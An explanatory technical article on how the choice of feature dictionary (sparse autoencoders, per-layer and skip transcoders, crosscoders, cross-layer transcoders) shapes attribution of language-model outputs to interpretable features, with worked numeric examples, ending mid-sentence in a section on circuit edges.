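# How the choice of feature dictionary affects attribution to interpretable features

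## What is a feature dictionary, and how does attribution use one?

Attribution methods explain what a neural network did on a particular input. A researcher takes one output of a language model, such as the word it predicted after a prompt, and scores how much each internal part of the model contributed to it. Most of the model's own parts are hard to interpret, which makes the scores hard to interpret too. Researchers therefore train a feature dictionary, a second network that re-expresses the model's internal activity through units called features, and attribute the output to those features instead. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as Korean text or a particular city. Researchers can build a dictionary in several ways, which can lead to different explanations of the same output.

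### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum to which every later layer adds its output. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

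Each layer adds two things to the stream. Its attention part carries information over from earlier tokens. Its MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron") works on one token at a time: it maps the token's vector to a larger set of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each of them, and maps the result back to the size of the stream. Those numbers in the middle are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the whole layer as

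$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $r^{(i)}$ is a token's residual stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ is the MLP output. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

### Why not use neurons?

Neurons are the obvious units for an explanation because they are already part of the model, but many are polysemantic, meaning they are active in several unrelated contexts. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A reader learns very little about an output from knowing that this neuron contributed to it.

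The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three features in a plane, whose directions lie 120° apart. If one feature is active with strength $t$, a readout along its own direction gives $t$, and one along either of the others gives $-t/2$. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so all three values are recovered exactly. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this state from one in which no feature is active. Superposition therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. Polysemantic neurons alone do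 not prove superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, two features at right angles also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions lie at 45° to the neuron axes.

How poorly neurons work as features is still an open question. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, were enough to reproduce its behaviour almost perfectly on a test of subject–verb agreement. That made the neuron circuits about as small as circuits built from dictionary features. However, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that two kinds of dictionary did substantially better than neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. These findings are compatible, because a small set of neurons can produce a behaviour even if each neuron also contributes to other behaviours.

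### The dictionary

A sparse dictionary has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $h$ into feature activations $z$, and a decoder, which turns those back into a vector $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c.$$

Each row of $U$ is the direction one feature reads along. The bias $b$ shifts the readings, and the activation function $\sigma$, in the simplest case a ReLU, sets most of them to zero. Each column of $D$ is the direction that one feature writes, and $c$ is a constant offset. There are many more features than dimensions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained such a dictionary on a one-layer transformer and found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons, according to Anthropic's summary of the work.

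Training minimises a loss with two terms, for example

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises activity. The concepts are not specified in advance; researchers name the features after training by looking at the text on which they are active. The design above is a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input. Other designs read at one place in the network and predict the vector at another, so their first term penalises errors in that prediction.

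An invented example with three dimensions and four features shows the steps. Let the encoder and decoder use the same directions, with no biases:

- feature 1: (1, 0, 0)
- feature 2: (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- feature 3: (0, 0.8, −0.6)
- feature 4: (−0.6, 0.8, 0)

The dot products of the activation $h = (2, 1, 2)$ with the four directions are 2, 2.2, −0.4 and −0.4. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves two active features. The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0, 0) and 2.2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) to get $\hat{h} = (2, 1.32, 1.76)$. The error, $h - \hat{h}$, is (0, −0.32, 0.24), and its squared length is 0.16. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the activity term is 0.1 × (2 + 2.2) = 0.42, so the loss on this vector is 0.16 + 0.42 = 0.58.

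### How researchers score a dictionary

L0 is the average number of features active on a token, which is 2 in the example. For a dictionary that covers several layers, it matters whether L0 is counted per layer or over all of them. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the target. If the average activation were zero, the single vector above would have an FVU of 0.16 / 9, or 1.8%. Real dictionaries have larger errors. The largest that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model had 10 million features, an L0 of 88 over all layers and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

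FVU weights each direction by how much it varies, even though the model may barely use a direction that varies a lot. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary sparse autoencoder had 593 features clustered around one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction after the first token hardly changed the model's output. A dictionary whose training also took the model's output into account had two features there.

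A more direct test is to replace the real activation with the reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the model's prediction loss increases. Many papers turn this increase into a percentage by comparing it with the increase from removing the activation. Some remove it by setting it to zero and others by setting it to its average, so their percentages are not comparable.

None of these numbers measures whether a person can understand the features. Researchers mostly assess that with automated interpretability scores. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the feature's actual activity. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly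 Interpretable Features in Language Models* that their features scored higher on average than neurons.

A high interpretability score on its own is poor evidence that training found the directions the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder directions close to their random starting points, and trained only the rest. These partly random dictionaries scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The trained parts did still learn something, and Shi and colleagues cite a harder test on which dictionaries with a frozen decoder did markedly worse. In that test, editing a few features has to change the model's answer in a specific way.

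### Attribution and ablation

Suppose a later part of the model computes an output $y$ from the example activation by weighting its three entries by 1, 0 and 2. Then $y = 2 + 4 = 6$. Since $h$ is the sum of one vector from each of the two active features plus the error, $y$ is the sum of their three contributions. Feature 1 contributes 2 × 1 = 2, feature 2 contributes 2.2 × 1.6 = 3.52, and the error contributes 0.48.

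In a real model the output is not a fixed weighted sum, so attribution uses the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if one feature's activation changed slightly. The simplest estimate of a feature's contribution is its activation times that gradient:

$$\text{attribution}_i = z_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}.$$

The method's main practical advantage is that one backward pass through the model computes this number for every feature. The same formula also works for units other than dictionary features. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used its absolute value for neurons on ten million prompts.

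Ablation measures a feature's effect directly instead of estimating it. The researcher sets the feature's activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, then reruns the model and measures the change in output. When everything downstream is linear, attribution and zero-ablation agree. In the example above, removing feature 2 lowers the output from 6 to 2.48, a drop equal to its attribution of 3.52. A single threshold can make them differ. Suppose the output is instead the amount by which the weighted sum exceeds 5, and zero otherwise. The output is now 1, and the gradients are the same as before, so the attributions are still 2 and 3.52. But removing either feature takes the sum below 5 and the output to zero, so each ablation gives a change of 1.

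Attribution and ablation can also disagree when neurons are redundant. Shilov and colleagues used attribution to find six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that, after the article "an", promote words beginning with a vowel. Removing any one of them did almost no damage, so an experimenter who ablated neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered. But removing all six changed the predictions drastically, with a median KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of 4.99.

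### Credit goes only to what the dictionary contains

Attribution divides an output among the units available. If the model used something for which the dictionary has no feature, attribution assigns that contribution to the error or to some other feature. For example, call the dictionary above A, and let dictionary B be identical except that feature 2 reads and writes along (0, 0, 1). The activation is still (2, 1, 2), and the output is still the plain weighted sum, 6.

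| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit to feature 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Credit to feature 2 | 3.52 | 4 |
| Credit to the error | 0.48 | 0 |
| Squared error as a share of squared length | 1.8% | 11.1% |

Both dictionaries give sums of 6. Dictionary B reconstructs the vector far worse than dictionary A, but its features account for the whole output because everything it misses lies in a direction that does not affect this output. Dictionary A has an error of 1.8%, and that error accounts for 8% of the output. A good FVU therefore does not guarantee a complete attribution. Even when an attribution is complete, the model may not use the credited features.

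In real models, reconstruction error can leave much of a behavior unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. When they traced the refusal, almost everything active on the scrambled words was reconstruction error. They could see that features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but could not trace what had activated them.

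Misplaced credit is harder to notice because nothing in the result looks missing. One well-studied cause is absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. The sparsity term in the loss encourages this by penalizing active features. For the word "short", a dictionary could activate one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short". If it instead adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature's output, it can leave the first feature inactive, which lowers the sparsity penalty and keeps the reconstruction exactly as good.

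Chanin and colleagues (2025), in work that Shi and colleagues review, studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They found a feature that tracked words beginning with S well in general but did not activate on "short". Ablating the feature for "short" cut the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared once they removed the first-letter direction from that feature's output. An attribution for this prompt would correctly include the "short" feature, but a reader would have no reason to suspect from its label that it also carried the first letter.

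## What does each type of dictionary read and write?

The formulas for a dictionary work on any vector. To train one, a researcher has to choose its hookpoints, the places in the network where it reads its input and writes its output. Each layer offers several. Splitting the earlier equation for a layer into an attention step and an MLP step shows where they are:

$$q^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)}, \qquad r^{(l)} = q^{(l)} + m^{(l)}.$$

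The vector $q^{(l)}$ is the stream halfway through the layer. In an invented example, it is (2, 1, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 0, 2), so the stream leaves the layer as (2, 1, 2), the activation from the earlier examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses the encoder and decoder given earlier. It reads a vector $h$ and reconstructs the same vector, so it has only one hookpoint. This vector can be the residual stream $r^{(l)}$, the MLP output $m^{(l)}$ or the attention output $a^{(l)}$.

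In the example, an SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct the whole sum, (2, 1, 2). It might have an active feature for the third entry, but that feature's activation doesn't show that the third entry is new and the other two were already there. A feature at layer 20 can therefore represent something that layer 3 computed and that has stayed in the stream since.

An SAE on MLP output reconstructs only (0, 0, 2), so its features describe what one layer adds. They don't describe why the layer adds it, because neither the SAE's encoder nor its loss uses the MLP's input. The same SAE would fit two MLPs that produced the same outputs from quite different inputs.

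A dictionary can read attention output either before or after the heads are merged. Each head in an attention layer produces its own vector, and a matrix called $W_O$ turns these into one vector that attention adds to the residual stream. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, joins the heads' vectors end to end and reads them before $W_O$. Each feature's direction then has a separate block of entries for each head, so a researcher can check which heads a feature comes from. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reads after $W_O$ in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The heads are already merged there, but the feature directions lie in the same space as the residual stream, so it is easier to see what each feature adds to it.

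The hookpoint also affects how much harm a reconstruction error does. An error in the residual stream distorts everything that later layers receive about a token, whereas an error in an MLP output distorts only one addition to the stream. Consistent with this, McDougall et al. found that splicing in a residual-stream SAE raised the model's loss more than splicing in one for MLP or attention output, even though the FVU was about the same at all three places. He et al. got a different order on Qwen3-1.7B, where the attention SAEs did worst. The two results are hard to compare because McDougall et al. report the increase in loss, while He et al. report how well the model recovers its original performance, and the two teams read attention on opposite sides of $W_O$.

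### Per-layer transcoders

A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output. With $x^{(l)}$ for the MLP's input, its equations are

$$z = \sigma(Ux^{(l)} + b), \qquad \hat{m}^{(l)} = Dz + c,$$

and training minimises $\|m^{(l)} - \hat{m}^{(l)}\|^2$ together with some pressure towards sparsity. A set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) has one such dictionary for each layer, and each of them trains separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe a transcoder as a wide ReLU MLP with one hidden layer, which approximates the original, narrower MLP. The hidden units are the features. Since a transcoder takes the same input as the MLP and produces the same kind of output, a researcher can remove the MLP and run the transcoder in its place.

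Ignoring normalization, a transcoder in the example has to turn (2, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 2). One feature can do this if it reads along (1, 0, 0) and writes along (0, 0, 1). Its activation is 2, and its output is exactly (0, 0, 2). Using this feature amounts to claiming that the MLP writes to the third entry when the first is present. An SAE on the MLP's output could have a feature that writes along the same direction, (0, 0, 1), but it would have to read along that direction too, so its encoder would only detect that the output is there.

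A transcoder feature can still read along a different direction than the MLP does. A feature that reads along (0, 2, 0) would have the same activation on this token and predict the output equally well. Training can distinguish the two features only on tokens where the first entry isn't twice the second. If the training text contains no such tokens, the reconstruction loss doesn't favor the feature that matches the MLP.

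### Skip transcoders

A skip transcoder adds a linear path from the input directly to the output:

$$\hat{m}^{(l)} = Dz + W_{\text{skip}}\,x^{(l)} + c.$$

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) proposed this design in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* because sparse features are limited in what they can express. A ReLU MLP divides its input space into regions and applies one linear function in each. That function has a relatively high rank, meaning that its output can vary in many independent directions. In an ordinary transcoder, each set of active features also gives a linear function, but its rank is at most the number of active features. With 32 active features, the smallest number that Paulo and colleagues tried, the output can vary in at most 32 independent directions while the same features stay active. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ has no such limit. Training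 starts with $D$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and $c$ at the average MLP output, so the transcoder begins as a constant function.

The skip path changes which computations need features. Suppose the example MLP copies the first entry of its input into the third on every token. An ordinary transcoder needs features to do this, but a skip transcoder can do the copying with $W_{\text{skip}}$ and use its features for whatever isn't linear. An attribution then assigns the (0, 0, 2) to the earlier features that wrote the 2 into the first entry, and this layer contributes no feature. The resulting account is shorter, and it is reasonable if the MLP only copies there, but researchers no longer have a label to read for the layer's contribution.

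Paulo and colleagues also point out that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ gives a "residual stream transcoder", which predicts the whole stream after the MLP, because $r^{(l)} = q^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$. This requires the identity to act on the stream itself. If the transcoder reads a normalized copy, adding the identity to its skip matrix adds that copy instead of the stream.

### Crosscoders

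Each dictionary above covers only one layer, so a feature that stays in the residual stream for many layers is duplicated across dictionaries. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case with five layers. Features 1 and 2 are present in all five, and the model combines them into feature 3, which is present in the last three. Separate SAEs would have 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, with many arrows between them that only show a feature persisting from one layer to the next. Ideally, a single dictionary over all five layers would need only three features.

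Lindsey and colleagues call such a dictionary a crosscoder. In its basic form, it adds up readings from every layer in a set $S$ and reconstructs all of those layers:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l \in S} U^{(l)} r^{(l)} + b\Big), \qquad \hat{r}^{(l)} = D^{(l)} z + c^{(l)}.$$

Each crosscoder feature has one activation per token but a separate decoder vector for each layer, so its direction can change from layer to layer. A crosscoder therefore treats a feature as the same in two layers if it is active on the same tokens. An earlier dictionary by Yun and colleagues also covered several layers but required each feature to keep the same direction in all of them. In a crosscoder for an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side. The features' directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but still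 drifted substantially, even across layers where a feature remained strong.

Crosscoders come in three forms, which differ in the order of reading and writing:

- An acausal crosscoder reads all of its layers and writes to all of them. This is the form in the equations above.
- In a weakly causal crosscoder, each feature reads one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones.
- In a strictly causal crosscoder, each feature writes only to places that come after the point where it reads.

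The order matters for attribution because an explanation is supposed to follow the model's computation forwards. A feature of an acausal crosscoder can help reconstruct layer 2 using information from layer 10 that the model had not yet computed at layer 2. Weak causality rules this out, but Lindsey and colleagues report that their weakly causal crosscoder needed a dictionary 3 to 4 times larger to match the acausal one.

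A weakly causal feature reconstructs its own input as well as later layers, so it works partly as an SAE. A strictly causal feature has to predict everything it writes, as a transcoder does. It can't predict some of the residual stream, because it reads only one token's stream and attention brings in information from other tokens. One solution Lindsey and colleagues suggest is to have the dictionary predict only the MLP outputs and to handle attention separately.

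They also trained a hybrid for a single MLP. Its features read only the stream before the MLP but reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Comparing the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors showed three clear groups: features only in the input, features in both the input and the output, and features only in the output, which the MLP had apparently just computed. One output-only feature was active on words for uniqueness in general, and its strongest inputs were features for particular words such as "special" and "exceptional". A standard transcoder doesn't sort its features this way because it reconstructs only the output.

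### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is the strictly causal form applied to MLP outputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues define the activations at layer $l$ as

$$z^{(l)} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(U^{(l)} x^{(l)}\big),$$

where JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The reconstruction of layer $l$'s MLP output is a sum over the features of layers 1 to $l$:

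$$\hat{m}^{(l)} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} D^{(k \to l)} z^{(k)}.$$

The matrix $D^{(k \to l)}$ holds the directions that layer $k$'s features write into layer $l$'s output. For three layers, the sums are

$$\hat{m}^{(1)} = D^{(1\to1)}z^{(1)},$$
$$\hat{m}^{(2)} = D^{(1\to2)}z^{(1)} + D^{(2\to2)}z^{(2)},$$
$$\hat{m}^{(3)} = D^{(1\to3)}z^{(1)} + D^{(2\to3)}z^{(2)} + D^{(3\to3)}z^{(3)}.$$

Suppose a CLT feature in layer 1 has an activation of 2 and writes along (0, 0, 1) in layer 1 and along (0, 0.5, 0) in layer 2. It contributes (0, 0, 2) to the first MLP output and (0, 1, 0) to the second. If a feature in layer 2 has an activation of 1 and writes along (1, 0, 0), the CLT reconstructs the second MLP output as (1, 1, 0). A PLT for layer 2 would have to produce all of (1, 1, 0) from features that read the stream at layer 2. In the CLT, the (0, 1, 0) depends only on what the first feature read at layer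 1, so it isn't affected by what attention adds to the stream between the two MLPs.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error summed over all layers, so the dictionaries of different layers have to learn together. The sparsity penalty on a token is

$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(s\,\|D_i^{(l)}\|\,z_i^{(l)}\big),$$

where $s$ is a constant and $D_i^{(l)}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ in layer $l$ end to end. The tanh function levels off at 1, so an active feature costs at most $\lambda$ however many layers it writes to. A set of PLTs that spread the same work over features in five layers would pay for all five.

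The basic crosscoder's sparsity penalty multiplies each activation by the sum of the lengths of the feature's decoder vectors, so the penalty for writing a vector of length 1 to four layers is four times the penalty for writing it to one. A CLT instead joins the four vectors into a single vector of length 2, so its penalty at most doubles, even before the tanh levels off. Lindsey and colleagues had already noted that joining the vectors gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of features active over all layers. They preferred the sum when they wanted to compare losses with those of separate SAEs.

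### How many decoders?

A set of PLTs for a model with $L$ layers has $L$ decoder matrices. In a CLT the features of layer 1 need $L$ of them, those of layer 2 need $L - 1$, and so on down to a single matrix for the last layer. The total is

$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}.$$

For a model with 36 layers, this makes 666 decoder matrices instead of 36. Each design has only 36 encoders.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs for a model of this depth, Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 features per layer. The model's stream has 4,096 dimensions, so each decoder matrix has about 134 million entries, and all 666 matrices together have about 89 billion. That is more than ten times the number of parameters in the model itself. PLTs with the same number of features would need about 4.8 billion decoder entries. This difference is the main reason CLTs take so much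 more compute to train, and it means that a CLT and a PLT with the same number of features are not the same size.

The number of decoder matrices depends on how many layers the dictionary covers, which can be fewer than the model has. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT covers 17 layers and has 153 decoder matrices.

### Before or after normalization

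So far we have used $x^{(l)}$ for the MLP's input without specifying exactly where a dictionary reads it. In most current models, a normalization step rescales the stream $q^{(l)}$ before the MLP receives it. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If those weights are all 1, (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) both become roughly (1.55, 0.77, 0), so the MLP gives the same output for both.

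A dictionary that reads before normalization gets different inputs in these two cases. With a ReLU and no biases, its features would be twice as active on (4, 2, 0), and it would predict an output twice as large, although the MLP's output hasn't changed. The dictionary has to learn features that limit this error on typical text. A dictionary that reads after normalization avoids this problem because it gets the same input as the MLP. But attribution becomes harder, because the path from an earlier feature to one of its features includes division by a number that depends on the whole stream. Attribution methods usually treat that number as constant.

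Many training recipes also rescale activations in a simpler way, which is easy to confuse with this. McDougall and colleagues divide all activations at a hookpoint by one fixed number during training, so that the same settings work for every layer, and undo the change afterwards. This doesn't imitate RMSNorm, because it keeps the vectors' relative lengths the same.

Released dictionaries differ in whether they read before or after the normalization. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders read just after it. Hanna and Piotrowski's Qwen3 transcoders also read the MLP's input after normalization. For layer 10 of Qwen3-4B, *10-TRANSCODER-HP* on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lists the hook name as `blocks.10.mlp.hook_in`. Hanna and Piotrowski also released a CLT for Gemma 2 2B, which Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* labels "Resid Mid", meaning the residual stream between attention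 and the MLP, before normalization. Comparing the Qwen3 transcoders with this CLT therefore changes the hookpoint as well as the architecture and the model.

A written description may not make clear whether a dictionary reads its input before or after normalization. Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* says the Gemma 3 CLTs read the residual stream "just before each MLP layer", which could mean either. McDougall and colleagues use "pre-MLP residual stream" for a vector that has already passed through RMSNorm. The hook name in a dictionary's configuration file is a safer guide.

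Gemma models also normalize the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The MLP-output SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 read the output after this second normalization, so they reconstruct the vector that is added to the stream.

### What researchers have released

Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, December 2025) includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers seven models but only one hookpoint. Its SAEs have between 32,000 and 128,000 features per layer and keep the 50 or 100 largest activations on each token. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used Hanna and Piotrowski's Qwen3 transcoders to trace how models choose between "a" and "an" before producing the word that follows.

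| Release | Models | Dictionaries and where they read |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | SAEs on the residual stream, on MLP output and on attention heads before $W_O$; transcoders with and without a skip path, after normalization; weakly causal crosscoders on four layers; CLTs for the 270M and 1B models only |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | SAEs on the residual stream at every layer |
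| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, some layers of 8B | SAEs on the residual stream, on MLP output and on attention output after $W_O$; residual stream only for 8B |
| Hanna and Piotrowski, PLTs | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Transcoders on the MLP's own input |
| Hanna and Piotrowski, CLT | Gemma 2 2B | CLT on the stream between attention and the MLP |

Gemma 3 270M and 1B are the only models in the table for which one team trained SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs. This makes them the easiest place to compare architectures without also changing the model or the training recipe, but both are very small by current standards. The table lists no CLT for an open model above 2 billion parameters, although Zhuo and colleagues have since published the weights of theirs for Qwen3-8B-Base.

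### The architectures side by side

The last column counts decoder matrices for a dictionary, or a set of dictionaries, that covers $L$ layers.

| Dictionary | Reads | Writes to | Has to reconstruct | Decoder matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the residual stream | Stream after layer $l$ | The same place | Everything written so far | $L$ |
| SAE on MLP output | MLP output of layer $l$ | The same place | What one MLP added | $L$ |
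| SAE on attention output | Attention output of layer $l$, before or after $W_O$ | The same place | What attention brought in | $L$ |
| PLT | MLP input of layer $l$ | MLP output of layer $l$ | The output, from the input | $L$ |
| Skip transcoder | MLP input of layer $l$ | MLP output of layer $l$ | The output, with help from a linear path | $L$, plus $L$ skip matrices |
| Acausal crosscoder | Stream at all $L$ layers | Stream at all $L$ layers | All the layers together | $L$ |
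| Weakly causal crosscoder | Stream at one layer per feature | Stream at that layer and later ones | Its own input and later layers | $L(L+1)/2$ |
| CLT | Stream before one MLP per feature | MLP outputs of that layer and later ones | Each MLP output, from features up to that layer | $L(L+1)/2$ |

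## How is behaviour attributed to sparse autoencoder features?

An SAE only reconstructs a vector that the model has already computed, so it can't replace a layer the way a transcoder can replace an MLP. To attribute an output to SAE features, researchers leave the layers as they are and rewrite the vectors that pass between them in terms of those features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general method that produces a circuit, a small set of features and connections that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject.

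### Inserting the dictionaries

The researcher first needs an SAE for each chosen hookpoint. For Pythia-70M, a very small open model, Marks and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the embeddings and on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of every layer. For Gemma 2 2B, they used Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2. Gemma Scope has SAEs for the same places except the embeddings.

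At each hookpoint the method rewrites the activation as

$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i + c + \varepsilon,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. The right-hand side equals $h$ exactly, so the model's output stays the same. But each $z_i$ and each $\varepsilon$ is now a separate node in the computation, and the researcher can ask how the output would change if that node changed.

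The error has to stay fixed while a feature changes. Dictionary A from the earlier example reconstructs (2, 1, 2) as (2, 1.32, 1.76), with an error of (0, −0.32, 0.24). Setting feature 2 to zero and recomputing the error changes the reconstruction to (2, 0, 0) and the error to (0, 1, 2), but their sum is still (2, 1, 2). If the error were recomputed each time, every feature would appear to have no effect. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error as a constant when they compute the gradients of features.

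### Estimating the effect of each feature

The method usually compares two prompts, for example "The teacher" (clean) and "The teachers" (patch). The researcher picks a number $m$ that measures the behaviour, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model runs on the clean prompt but $a$ takes its value from the patch prompt:

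$$\text{IE}(a) = m\big(\text{clean} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(\text{clean}).$$

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every feature on every token. Attribution patching estimates it with a first-order formula instead:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. When there is only one prompt, Marks and colleagues use zero as the patch value. For a feature, the formula then gives the negative of its activation times its gradient, which is the earlier simple attribution with the sign reversed.

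Suppose the clean activation is (2, 1, 2), the patch activation is (2, 1, 0), and the output is again the weighted sum with weights 1, 0 and 2. Dictionary A gives:

| Node | Clean value | Patch value | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −2.56 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.96 |
| Error | (0, −0.32, 0.24) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | −0.48 |

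The effects add up to −4, which matches the output's fall from 6 to 2. Feature 1 contributes 2 to the clean output but gets no credit because it is equally active on both prompts. Feature 3 gets credit even though it is inactive on the clean prompt. The choice of the second prompt therefore partly determines which features enter the circuit.

### When the linear estimate fails

These estimates are exact only because everything after the activation is linear. Suppose instead that the output equals a feature's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for any higher activation. The feature's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the patch prompt. The gradient is zero at an activation of 3, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0. But changing the activation from 3 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1.

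Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over $N$ points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{IG}}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Marks and colleagues use ten points, with $\alpha$ = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, which in the example correspond to activations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The gradient is 1 at the first four points and 0 at the other six, so its average is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2. This is 20% too large, but much closer than 0.

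The drawback is that the method can't move two nodes along their paths at the same time if one affects the other, so the extra computation grows with the number of points and the depth of the model.

Marks and colleagues compared estimates from attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects on 30 prompts. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was clearly better there, and they used it for their main results.

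### From scores to a circuit

The researcher averages each node's estimated effect over a dataset and keeps the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. If all prompts follow one template, the same feature on two different tokens counts as two nodes. Otherwise, the researcher sums a feature's effects over all tokens before averaging. Either way, a feature that raises $m$ on half of the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half has an average of zero and is discarded.

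An edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $v$ measures how much $u$ changes $m$ through its direct effect on $v$:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to v) = \nabla_v m \cdot \nabla_u v\big|_{\text{nodes between fixed}} \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

Holding the intermediate nodes fixed keeps an edge's measured effect from including what other edges already account for. A separate threshold removes weak edges. In Pythia's circuit for one kind of sentence, Marks and colleagues kept nodes with an effect above 0.1 and edges with an effect above 0.01.

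### Why edges through an MLP depend on the prompt

The middle factor in the edge formula is the difficult one. Take a feature that writes along $d$ into an MLP's input, and an SAE feature that reads the MLP's output along $e$. Suppose the MLP's neuron $n$ reads along $w_n$ and writes along $o_n$. Ignoring normalization, and as long as the later feature is active, the rate at which it changes with the earlier one is

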